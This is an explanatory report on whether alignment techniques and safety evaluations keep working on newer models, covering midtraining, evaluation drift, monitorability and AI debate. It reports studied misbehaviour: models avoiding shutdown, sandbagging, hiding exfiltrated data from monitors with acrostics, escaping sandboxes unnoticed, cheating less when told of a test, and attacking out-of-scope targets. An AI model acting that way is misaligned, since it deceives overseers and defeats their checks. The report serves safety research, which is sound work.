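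An alignment method kept for later use must work on models that are both larger and trained differently from those it was tested on. The developer who adopts it will add it to a newer training pipeline and will probably follow it with much more reinforcement learning than its inventors tested.

### Does good behaviour survive later training?

Whether alignment training keeps working seems to depend on what the later training rewards. *Alignment Pretraining*, from January 2026, tested fairly gentle later training. The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the data, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices and behaved well. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned but useful to the AI, such as by avoiding a shutdown. The model trained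 without the added documents chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with them. On 1,503 questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the rates were 40% and 6%.

Both models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of two passes through 2.15 million conversations, then training on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the treated model did so 9% of the time.

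A third model was trained on extra documents about AIs behaving badly. It was worse than the ordinary model before post-training, at 51%, but better than the ordinary model afterwards, possibly because post-training can more easily suppress behaviour that a model has already learned to represent. Anyone who had stored only the earlier result would have wrongly expected the extra documents to make the post-trained model worse.

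The researchers trained each model only once, and their post-training included no reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks, which developers now use heavily. OpenAI's follow-up study, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), included this kind of training. Midtraining is a late stage of pretraining that uses a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) summarise OpenAI's result as discouraging because the effects tended to disappear as the models learned to reason and brought no clear improvement on more realistic tests.

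Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic had more success. They took four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had trained on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, and put all four through reinforcement learning. The three versions kept their advantage over the fourth, and the researchers concluded that the documents and the reinforcement learning strengthened each other's effects. But they had deliberately chosen training environments that target harmlessness, and even the version without the documents improved. The experiment therefore shows that good behaviour can survive training that also encourages it, but is weaker evidence that it would survive months of reinforcement learning on programming and mathematics.

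Reinforcement learning can also be the alignment method itself. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) describes an experiment at OpenAI that replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations in fields such as health, law and engineering. In these conversations, the model was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. It did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations than a model that started from the same point and used the same compute, with an average improvement of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

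The reward mattered more than the conversations. When OpenAI used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of the ten evaluations it checked improved significantly. The method did increase refusals in everyday chats from 1.5% to 2.7%, a drawback that a developer might notice.

To test persistence, OpenAI then fine-tuned the model to give bad medical advice. Its score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, while a comparison model's fell by 0.36. Their medical scores fell by similar amounts, 0.31 and 0.35 on the main health test. The comparison model had not gone through any reinforcement learning, so the experiment does not show that the beneficial traits made the difference. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of reinforcement learning may make any behaviour harder to change, whatever it rewards.

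In the usual kind of reinforcement learning, a model practises on its own outputs, so training can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces. This plausibly gives some protection, because a bad reward has few chances to reinforce harmful behaviour that the model almost never produces. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) tested whether this protection comes from safety training or from size by putting two base models with about 7 billion parameters through the same reinforcement learning as their safety-trained versions. The protection came from safety training, but whether safety training reduced or increased harmful behaviour depended on the design of the training environment, so a developer can't count on it everywhere.

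Fine-tuning on examples someone else wrote lacks this protection, because the model learns from them whether or not it would have produced them. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites earlier work in which even harmless examples weakened safety training.

### How few conflicting examples it takes

Baines and colleagues measured how much contrary data a midtraining method can tolerate. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, then trained some models on documents about following a seven-clause charter and others on documents about keeping costs as low as possible. Next, they trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest cost pointed to the same crew, so the examples did not show which motive was right. Finally, they tested the models on cases where the two motives conflicted.

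With GLM-4.5-Air, an open model of about 110 billion parameters, the documents determined which motive the model followed. The charter model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the cost model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive lowered these rates to 13% and 46%, even though the models had read 190 million tokens of documents.

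The failure was also hard to detect in ordinary conversation. The charter model that now chose by cost still gave answers that showed knowledge of the charter and stated a preference for it, about as often as the model that followed the charter. A developer who checked a stockpiled method by asking the model about its values would have concluded that the method had worked.

Later training can also weaken earlier learning that it does not cover. In another experiment, models read documents about a fictional programming language called Python 4. They were then fine-tuned on 1,024 examples, of which a tenth were ordinary chat and the rest demonstrated four of the language's rules. The table shows how often the models used four other rules, which appeared in the documents but not in the examples.

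| Model | More documents for larger models: before and after fine-tuning | Same documents for every model: before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 12 billion parameters | 48%, 9% | 39%, 8% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 60%, 24% | 49%, 26% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 110 billion | 75%, 50% | 41%, 11% |

On the left, larger models seem to retain much more. On the right, where every model was trained on the same 40 million tokens, the largest model did little better than the smallest, so its advantage on the left probably came from training on more tokens. The effect of a recipe that specifies a fixed number of documents might fade faster on a larger model than expected.

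These tasks are invented, and the researchers ran most conditions only once. They also note that AI companies may have better versions of the method. Still, 2% is a small amount, and a real pipeline contains a lot of data that nobody has checked against the intended values.

### Does the recipe work on another model?

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Anthropic and its fellowship programme, is the most useful case for repeatability because other people have tried to reproduce its method. The method first trains a model on synthetic documents about its specification, the text that sets out how it should behave and why. Alignment fine-tuning then trains it on examples of that behaviour. The documents are meant to supply the reasons for the behaviour, since a model trained on examples alone may learn the wrong ones.

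In one example, two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, learned from identical chats to prefer cream cheese to Brie. One copy had earlier been trained on documents that attributed such preferences to affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. Afterwards, the first tended to prefer affordable items in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

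The serious test used two models from the Chinese company Alibaba in scenarios where an AI agent could harm people to avoid being replaced.

| Misaligned behaviour | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the alignment training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Specification documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The method worked on both models, but its advantage over fine-tuning alone was 43 percentage points on the older model and only 7 on the newer one. On Qwen3, fine-tuning with written reasoning matched the method when the researchers used enough examples. Li and colleagues say harder tests are needed, since the results for both methods were close to zero by then. They also warn that the benefit might not last when developers do a lot of reasoning training. A stockpiled method can thus lose its value simply because the standard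 alternative has improved.

Baines and colleagues reproduced the main result closely. They measured 3.3% and 10.7% on the models the original team released, and 6% and 10.9% on models they trained themselves. The method also helped when some fine-tuning examples contradicted the specification, though less than the original paper suggested. When 2% of the examples did so, misalignment in Qwen2.5 rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% without the documents. When 20% did, misalignment reached 67%, about where the model had started.

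The cheese experiment transferred less reliably. The replication covered six models from different families and asked a stricter question than whether the documents had any effect. Documents that praise American things might make a model more pro-American by themselves, with no help from the cheese. The claim is that they change what the model learns from the fine-tuning, so the researchers calculated

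interaction = T(both) − T(fine-tuning only) − T(documents only) + T(neither),

where T is how strongly the model shows the value. Suppose the four scores are 0.70, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.45. Adding the documents to the fine-tuning raises the score by 0.20, but the documents alone would have raised it by 0.15, so the interaction is only 0.05.

| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | **+0.160** |
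| Gemma | **+0.115** | +0.043 |
| OLMo | −0.008 | **+0.092** |
| Qwen | −0.025 | +0.020 |
| Mistral Nemo | **+0.199** | +0.010 |
| Granite | **+0.084** | **+0.062** |

Six of the twelve results (in bold) are clearly positive, Gemma's on America is marginal, and the other five are indistinguishable from zero. Nemo has the largest effect for one value and almost none for the other, so a method that works on a model with one specification may not work on the same model with another. The comparison is not exact, because some of the original data and scoring code was unavailable, and the replication trained each version once where the original used four runs. Future users would face the same difficulties, and if a recipe is stored without its data and scoring code, they may be unable to tell whether the method failed or they reproduced it poorly.

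A method can also fail on a small model but work on larger ones. In the trading experiments, documents had no effect at any dose on a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, but they steered models with 12 billion or more. A researcher who tested only the small model would have discarded the method. When fine-tuning demonstrated only five of the seven charter clauses, documents raised compliance with the other two from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air. The two models come from different families, so size may not be the only reason GLM-4.5-Air improved more.

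The new model's training method may matter as much as its size. In a further experiment with a Gemma 4 model, documents about the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points over a control when the model then learned the task from examples (supervised fine-tuning). The difference was 8 points when it learned the same task by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. A version that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Developers who validated a method with supervised fine-tuning therefore need to test it again if they switch that stage to reinforcement learning, even if nothing else changes.

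Anthropic has the longest record of reusing alignment training methods on new models. It has applied the techniques in *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and reports improvements. These results are encouraging, but the company also improved its other training data, environments and rewards in the same period, so the techniques may not account for all of the improvement. Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale.

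### Newer releases are not always safer

Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, tested whether safety improved across four generations of Google's open Gemma models, as one might expect if alignment methods carried over reliably. An automated search looked for prompts that would make a model give a harmful answer and kept the best one it found for each of many types. A second AI model judged the answers. Mitra ran the search three times on each generation, then tried every resulting set of prompts on the other three generations.

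| | Gemma 1 (7B) | Gemma 2 (9B) | Gemma 3 (12B) | Gemma 4 (31B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archived prompts that produced harm in the model searched | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| The same, cybercrime only | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| The same, misinformation only | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |
| Standard test prompts, without any search | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

Gemma 3 did worst overall in every run and Gemma 4 did best on average, but the evidence is thin. With three results per model, a comparison of two models cannot produce a p-value below 0.10. Six results can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and even if every Gemma 3 result is higher than every Gemma 2 result, that split and its mirror image account for 2 of the 20. The first version of the paper reported p-values of 0.030 and 0.032, but in November 2026 Mitra withdrew them, saying a software error had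 produced them, and stopped claiming statistical significance.

The revision also changed what counts as a success. The first version counted every answer that was not a refusal, which gave rates of 34% to 69%, although many of those answers were harmless. The new rates still depend on the judge, since a larger model labelled only 34 of 46 answers harmful when the judge had labelled all 46 harmful.

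A test suite that only replays prompts that worked on older models would be biased towards making newer models look safe. In the replays, prompts found on one generation rarely worked on another, with success rates of 1.4% to 7.9%. The Gemma 2 archive succeeded 19.0% of the time on Gemma 2, while archives from other generations succeeded 4.5% to 6.7% of the time on Gemma 3. Someone who had saved the Gemma 2 archive would have concluded that Gemma 3 was much safer, but a fresh search showed the opposite. The Gemma 2 prompts were bound to look weaker elsewhere because the search had selected them for working on Gemma 2, and newer archives also did poorly on older models. The standard prompts, which nobody had selected for any generation, did reveal the problem.

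*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, published in February 2026 by researchers at the data company Appen, avoids this bias by giving the same 726 prompts to both generations of four model families. Professional testers wrote the prompts, half of which included images, and people rated the answers. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave harmful answers more often than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, while Mistral's Pixtral and Alibaba's Qwen models improved slightly. Claude remained the safest family and Pixtral the least safe.

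The newer GPT and Claude models also refused less often. Since the raters counted refusals as harmless, a developer could raise a model's harm rate by making it less quick to refuse, without weakening any other part of its training.

Other measurements have risen steadily. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that OpenAI's models improved on the beneficial traits the study measured from o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Whether safety rises or falls between releases thus depends on the developer and the measure.

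### Why a worse model does not mean a failed technique

None of these comparisons can show that a particular technique stopped working, because each release changes many things at once. Gemma 3 was larger than Gemma 2 and was the first in the series to accept images. Google may also have changed the data or post-training, or the model's greater ability may have given the search more to exploit. Mitra could not separate these explanations without details of the training. The Appen researchers had the same problem, since they could reach the models only through the developers' services. Outsiders often do not know whether two releases used the same technique.

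A model's overall rate of harmful answers can be misleading about whether a technique still works. Suppose a technique lowers that rate by 10 percentage points on both the old model and the new one. It brings the old model's rate down from 30% to 20%. Because of other changes, the new model's rate would be 45% without the technique, and is 35% with it. The measured rate rises from 20% to 35% even though the technique works as well as before. Now suppose the technique does nothing on the new model, but better data has brought the rate down to 15%. The new model then looks safer than the old one even though the technique has failed.

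To tell these cases apart, a developer has to train the new model with and without the technique and give both versions the same later training. For methods that act during pretraining, this doesn't have to involve training two models from scratch. In *Alignment Pretraining*, models made 13.2% misaligned choices after post-training when the documents were added throughout training, and 15.2% when they were added only in the last 1% of base training. A developer could therefore split a nearly finished base model into two copies, add the documents to one, and compare the copies after post-training.

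## When a result changes, has the technique failed or the test?

Training a new model with and without a technique shows what the technique does only if the test still measures what it used to. Tests drift even when nobody edits them. Models learn to recognise them, their questions enter training data, scores reach the maximum, someone replaces the judge model, or a fixed compute budget becomes too small. Any of these can make a working technique look broken, or the reverse. OpenAI's sandbagging test drifted in a less obvious way. It kept producing scores after the model stopped showing the behaviour the test was meant to measure.

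### How a monitorability test came to score noise

The test measures whether a monitor can tell from a model's reasoning that the model is deliberately answering wrongly. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, the full paper behind OpenAI's December 2025 results, Guan, Wang and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. One version of the prompt contained only the question. The other added a wrong answer and a warning that OpenAI would not release a model with advanced knowledge of the weapons in question.

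Nobody can tell from a single wrong answer whether it was deliberate, so the test compares rates:

total effect = p₁ − p₀,

where p₁ is the share of wrong answers with the warning and p₀ the share without it. Suppose the model gets a question wrong in 6 of 30 runs without the warning and 24 of 30 with it. The total effect is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the warning caused at least 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 75% of the wrong answers in the second condition. As in the tests of looped models, a good monitor should flag at least that share.

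The score on this test fell late in the training run of OpenAI's o3 model, as it would if the model were learning to hide its deliberate mistakes. However, the average total effect fell almost to zero over the same period, and the paper had already questioned the metric. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) confirmed that the metric was misleading, because the model was mostly making ordinary mistakes. Many of the late wrong answers came on questions where the warning made little difference, and often they were not the wrong answer that the prompt had supplied.

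The old rule left out a question only if its measured total effect was zero or negative. Suppose the model errs in 20% of runs with or without the warning. With 30 runs per condition, chance alone produces more errors in the warning condition about 44% of the time. If the model makes 8 errors with the warning and 5 without, the apparent effect is 0.1, and under the test the monitor is expected to flag at least 37.5% of the eight. None of the eight is deliberate, so a perfect monitor flags none and scores zero. OpenAI also dropped a dataset when more than 90% of its questions showed no positive effect, but with so many questions passing by chance, this safeguard was unlikely to trigger.

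Demanding a larger effect does not solve the problem if the same runs both select the questions and produce the score. In the example, a question with no real effect needs a lucky gap of about 20 percentage points to look statistically significant, and the score then treats those 20 points as real. OpenAI's remedy separates the two jobs:

1. Randomly split the 30 runs in each condition into groups of 18 and 12.
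2. On the 18, keep only questions whose total effect is more than 1.96 times its standard error.
3. On the 12, calculate the monitor's score for those questions, leaving out any whose effect is no longer positive.
4. Average the scores, but report nothing if fewer than 10% of the questions qualify.

Luck in the first group cannot inflate the results in the second. If the warning has no effect on any question, only about 2.5% should pass step 2, short of the 10% needed. When OpenAI applied the method to the old data, the share was below 10% from about step 600 of the training run onward, so the apparent decline disappeared from the results.

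The model had apparently become less inclined to sandbag, which is welcome, but the test could no longer show whether a monitor would catch the model if it did sandbag. A developer who had stored only the score would have concluded that the monitor was failing. Storing the total effect and the number of eligible questions with each score would prevent that mistake. Guan and colleagues also recommend interventions with large effects, more runs when the effect is small, and open-ended questions, which models rarely answer correctly by chance.

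Other scores that count only some runs can mislead in a similar way. In December 2026, UK AISI published tests of whether models could escape a simulated sandbox (an environment that restricts what they can do) without alerting a monitor. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of the attempts it carried out in the weakest sandbox, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused, so Mythos escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. A later model that refused less often could escape more often overall even if its success rate per attempt fell.

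### Ceilings, leaked questions and new judges

A test can no longer measure how good a model is once the model gets nearly everything right. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reran the tasks behind Redwood Research's forecast of what models can do without written reasoning. The method fits a curve of success rate against the time each task takes a person, then finds where the curve crosses 50%. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, compared with 4 for GPT-5.5, and there were too few long tasks to show at what task length its success rate would fall.

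Assumptions changed the estimate of Astra's horizon far more than any new data did. On the 31 short-answer benchmarks, the curve gave a horizon of 150 minutes. When the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours on which they assumed Astra would score zero, the estimate fell to 19 minutes. Removing the benchmarks with little variation in Astra's results gave about 9 minutes. When a commenter asked what justified the assumed zeros, the researchers pointed to Astra's poor results on some much shorter puzzles, such as 31% on sudoku, and settled on a rough range of 15 to 40 minutes.

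UK AISI's estimate for maths, about 31 minutes, falls within that range, but it came with a warning that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the short-answer benchmarks are also public, so contamination could have inflated both figures.

OpenAI's jailbreak tests include a partial check for this kind of problem. Other models write prompts that try to trick the tested model, and half of these come from an attacker that OpenAI never used to generate training data. A model that had only learned to resist the familiar attacker would do much worse on that half. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) proposes that companies instead try to prevent the problem by filtering descriptions of particular tests and oversight methods out of pretraining data. Cam acknowledges that the case rests largely on intuition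 and conceptual arguments.

Replacing the judge can change a score even if the tested model and the questions stay the same. OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor for its 2025 monitorability results and GPT-5.6 Sol for Astra's results. Monitorability depends on both the reasoning and the monitor reading it, so a better monitor could keep the score steady while the reasoning became harder to follow. OpenAI's comparison of Astra with Sol avoids this problem by using one monitor for both, but the problem would affect a comparison of the 2025 and 2026 scores.

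Reading the transcripts behind a score can also change how the score should be interpreted. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra seemed easier than Sol to monitor from its actions alone, but most of the difference came from two Sol cases that the monitor missed. In another, both models smuggled out the same confidential figures. The monitor did catch Astra more often, but this was because Astra hid the figures in conspicuous blocks of code, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics. Astra's higher score therefore didn't show that it was more honest.

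### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness is harder to correct for, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or worse if it thinks nothing is at stake. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from real use. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each of the three closed families, the newest model did best. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

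These measurements can drift too. *EvalDetectBench* found that questions chosen to bring out one model's awareness could understate another's by up to 0.08, which is more than the 0.05 gap between the oldest and newest OpenAI models in the study.

A model may also recognise a test when asked without acting on that knowledge. When OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol in the full set, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded those cases. If awareness explained Astra's better behaviour, excluding them should have shrunk its advantage. This is good evidence that awareness the models wrote down doesn't explain the difference, but unwritten awareness could still have played a part.

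A small experiment on a newer model found a much larger effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Anthropic models in an environment that tempts them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Runs with a shortcut | Without the line | With the line | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | −4 points |
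| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | −27 points |

The last column is the total effect again, with the line as the intervention. The newer model cheated less often than the older one, by 23 points without the line and 46 points with it, so an obvious test would have made the improvement look twice as large. The experiment covers one environment and took only a few days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

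Anthropic's own audits suggest that a model's awareness of being tested often affects its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. It criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

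That missing estimate makes a large difference. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30 of 1,000 test runs, awareness of being tested shapes its choices in 430, and all the misbehaviour occurs in the other 570. If those 570 are representative of ordinary use, the true rate is 30 ÷ 570, or about 5% instead of 3%. But if the model would have misbehaved in all 430 if it hadn't recognised the test, the rate is 46%. The number of aware runs is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

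A model's awareness that it is being tested can also make a bad result less informative. In a UK AISI simulation of difficult cybersecurity tasks, Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the 60 runs are weaker evidence of danger. However, UK AISI did not dismiss the result, because models from other developers had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before overstepping in earlier incidents.

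### When the budget is too small

Most tests of AI agents limit how many tokens an agent can use on a task. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that a once-generous limit can hide much of what a newer model can do. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% success rate on the institute's cybersecurity tasks that take humans about 2 hours. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased that task length to about 14 hours. The trend in task length across models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

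A token limit affects longer tasks most, because the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a person would take. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. On a health benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

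Testing a stockpiled safeguard with a small token budget is likely to produce false reassurance. Suppose researchers test a monitor by asking an agent to sabotage a project without being caught. If the agent runs out of tokens first, they will record a failed attempt and may credit the monitor. Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so the error tends to grow with each generation. AISI recommends testing at several budgets and checking whether the results are still rising at the largest.

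### Finding out which one changed

Suppose a stockpiled monitor caught 90% of an old model's misbehaviour but catches only 60% of a new model's. Three further tests can help find the cause.

The first check is to rerun the old model on the current version of the test, with the current judge, software and budget. If its score has moved, the test has changed. OpenAI did something similar when it introduced its new filter, adding updated results to the system cards of o3 and several GPT-5 models. This check is only possible if someone has kept the old model. Saved transcripts are a partial substitute, because a new judge can rescore them, but they can't show what the old model would have done with a larger budget.

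Next, the developer gives the new model fresh questions, written with the original procedure but never published. The old model should answer them too, because the fresh set may be harder. Suppose the monitor scores 90% on the old model with the stored questions and 84% with the fresh ones, and 91% and 70% on the new model. The fresh set's greater difficulty accounts for about 6 points of the new model's 21-point drop, and the other 15 suggest that training has made the stored questions unrepresentative.

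The third test checks whether the evaluation can still detect a problem by running it on a copy of the new model with a known flaw. Guan and colleagues planted flaws in two models by rewarding them for obscuring their reasoning. Their evaluations clearly detected the model that learned to obscure its reasoning in general. The other model had been rewarded only for avoiding three topics, and its monitorability fell in just one of 13 evaluations. The planted flaw therefore needs to resemble the one the technique is meant to catch.

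| Old model, current test | New model, fresh questions | Copy with a known flaw | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score has moved | Hard to interpret | Hard to interpret | The judge, software or budget changed |
| Same as before | Low score | Monitor misses the flaw | The monitor no longer works on this model |
| Same as before | Low score | Monitor catches the flaw | The behaviour has become rare or taken a new form |
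| Same as before | High score | Monitor misses the flaw | The test is too easy, or the monitor has a blind spot |
| Same as before | High score | Monitor catches the flaw | The monitor still works under these conditions |

In the third case, counting how often the behaviour actually occurs separates the two explanations, as it did for the sandbagging test.

None of these steps reliably detects a model that recognises tests, since fresh questions may look as artificial as stored ones. Adding peralice's one-line statement to half of the runs is an easy extra check. A large change in behaviour would show that the model acts differently when it knows it is being tested, but a small change is harder to interpret because the model may have recognised the test without being told.

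## Do methods built on theory stay valid longer than methods tuned by experiment?

All the validations described so far test techniques on particular models. Some people in the field think no amount of such testing is enough, because the first truly dangerous model will differ too much from any model people could safely practise on. If they are right, retesting a stockpiled technique at every release gives false comfort, and a technique deserves trust only if theory explains why it should keep working.

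### Can tests on a weaker model justify trust in a stronger one?

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicts a "sharp left turn", in which AI systems at some point start to work very well in domains far beyond their training, including domains that let them reshape the world as humans do and chimpanzees don't. He expects that their alignment will not carry over to these domains. In a follow-up post, he adds that the turn would probably break many of the alignment properties a system had before. A stockpile of alignment techniques would then lose much of its value all at once, with no sign of this beforehand in its test records.

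Supporters of this view often appeal to evolution. Evolution built human brains slowly, and human abilities then grew far faster than evolution could have improved them, so AI training might also produce something that improves faster than training could improve it. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that almost everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and that human abilities took off once people could pass on their learning through culture. AI training has no such bottleneck to remove, so Pope argues that the human case gives no reason to expect a similar jump.

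*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that explaining one episode in human history is no reason to stop citing evolution altogether, since the same standard would rule out most arguments from precedent. That seems fair, but Pope is still right on the narrower point that the best-known precedent had a cause that AI training lacks. His point does not show that alignment will keep up with capability. A technique can also weaken without any sudden change, as chain-of-thought monitoring did between two successive OpenAI models.

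Other critics of Soares argue that techniques have so far tended to work better on more capable models. That pattern would not hold if a model were scheming against its developers. It might not hold even without scheming, because a recipe with a fixed training time and an imperfect reward could lead a more capable model to exploit the reward's flaws further.

*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the dispute, suggests that the two camps disagree partly because they assume different amounts of AI autonomy and human supervision. In a comment on the review, an optimist expects developers to learn from each generation of AI and add whatever is missing to the next one's training, except when AI improves itself without human involvement. The writer of a reply, who admits to being uncharitable, objects that this view amounts to expecting no sharp left turn because none has happened yet.

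Shah and colleagues rely on the assumption that the optimist needs, which they call "approximate continuity". It means that general capabilities will not jump far ahead while inputs such as compute and research effort grow gradually. Developers can then test their methods at each step and prepare only for the next several scales. This helps less with an unused technique, because testing at each step works when each step is small. If nobody has tested a technique for three model generations, it has to handle the changes from all three at once.

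In August 2026, two commenters on the forum LessWrong disagreed about whether experiments could answer this question. One asked whether researchers with only GPT-4o could have developed, in up to five years, techniques that would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. If not, the commenter would have almost no hope of aligning superhuman AI at the first attempt. The other replied that experiments can show that a technique does not transfer, but cannot show that it will transfer to models that do not exist yet. This commenter added that developers will at some point take a step they cannot reverse, and that it may be the step least like anything before it.

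The second commenter is right that no number of successes can prove that a technique will work on every future model. But a developer usually only needs to know whether it will work on the next one, and a run of successes is evidence of that, though weaker than one might expect. Suppose a technique has worked on three generations in a row, and each generation is an independent draw from the same distribution. At the 95% confidence level, its failure rate could still be as high as 63%, because 0.37³ is about 0.05. Lowering that upper bound below 5% would take 59 successes in a row.

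Failures, too, are less decisive than the exchange implies, because the test itself may be flawed. A developer who can safely run a technique on the new model also need not extrapolate from old ones. The argument against testing is therefore strongest for a model that is too dangerous to test, or one that behaves well only because it recognises the test. The GPT-4o experiment would still be informative, although the breach would be easier to prevent for researchers who already know about it.

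### What a proof offers, and how debate works

A proof has to state the assumptions its result depends on, which are the A in M(F) ∧ A → I, whereas a test usually leaves many of them unstated. The developer of a new model can therefore check whether each assumption of a proof still holds. Sometimes the model's design is all they need for this, as with the conditions under which linear probes should work or the upper bound on opaque serial depth.

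Debate between AI systems has an unusually well-developed theory. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to train AIs on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AIs, often called Alice and Bob, argue about an answer, and a human judge rewards the winner. Each exchange narrows the dispute. In one example, Alice writes a large change to a program, and Bob claims that one function returns a wrong value. Alice traces the function step by step. Bob disputes a single step, which calls a library, and Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob replies that the documentation describes a different version, so the judge now has to check only the version number.

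The 2018 theorem covers PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the question, however long it takes. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge whose time has the same polynomial limit can reach the right answer to any of these problems.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little the judge would have to read. Suppose Alice's answer rests on a computation with s simple steps. She writes out the result of every step, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂ s bits, and then three more bits: the result of that step and its two inputs. The total is

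log₂ s + 3,

or 23 bits for a computation of about a million steps.

### How obfuscated arguments broke the early protocol

Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, describe experiments in which people acted as both debaters and judges. They fixed several problems by changing the rules. For example, they let the opponent question a saved copy of a debater who had made an ambiguous statement, so that the debater couldn't reinterpret it later. But they found no fix for what they call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could find the error.

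The simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. Quick tests show that it has prime factors without revealing them. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into the claims that there is no prime factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number. If the debate moves on to one half, the dishonest debater splits it again. The dishonest debater can also attack the honest proof in the same way, by insisting that some step must be wrong without identifying it.

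Judges could probably learn to reject this particular trick, so Barnes and Christiano did not expect it to cause trouble. However, they could build less obvious versions for all the physics questions they were studying. In these versions, the dishonest debater keeps adding subclaims that sound plausible but have about an even chance of being false if the main answer is false. After enough rounds, the judge has accepted several false claims, and these can support almost any conclusion. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters had enough computing power to verify.

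The 2018 theorem was still true, but it assumed unlimited computing power, which no real AI system has, so it had never applied to one. Its defenders can at least point out that the failure came from an explicit assumption. Other researchers had identified that assumption as the weak point years before the experiments.

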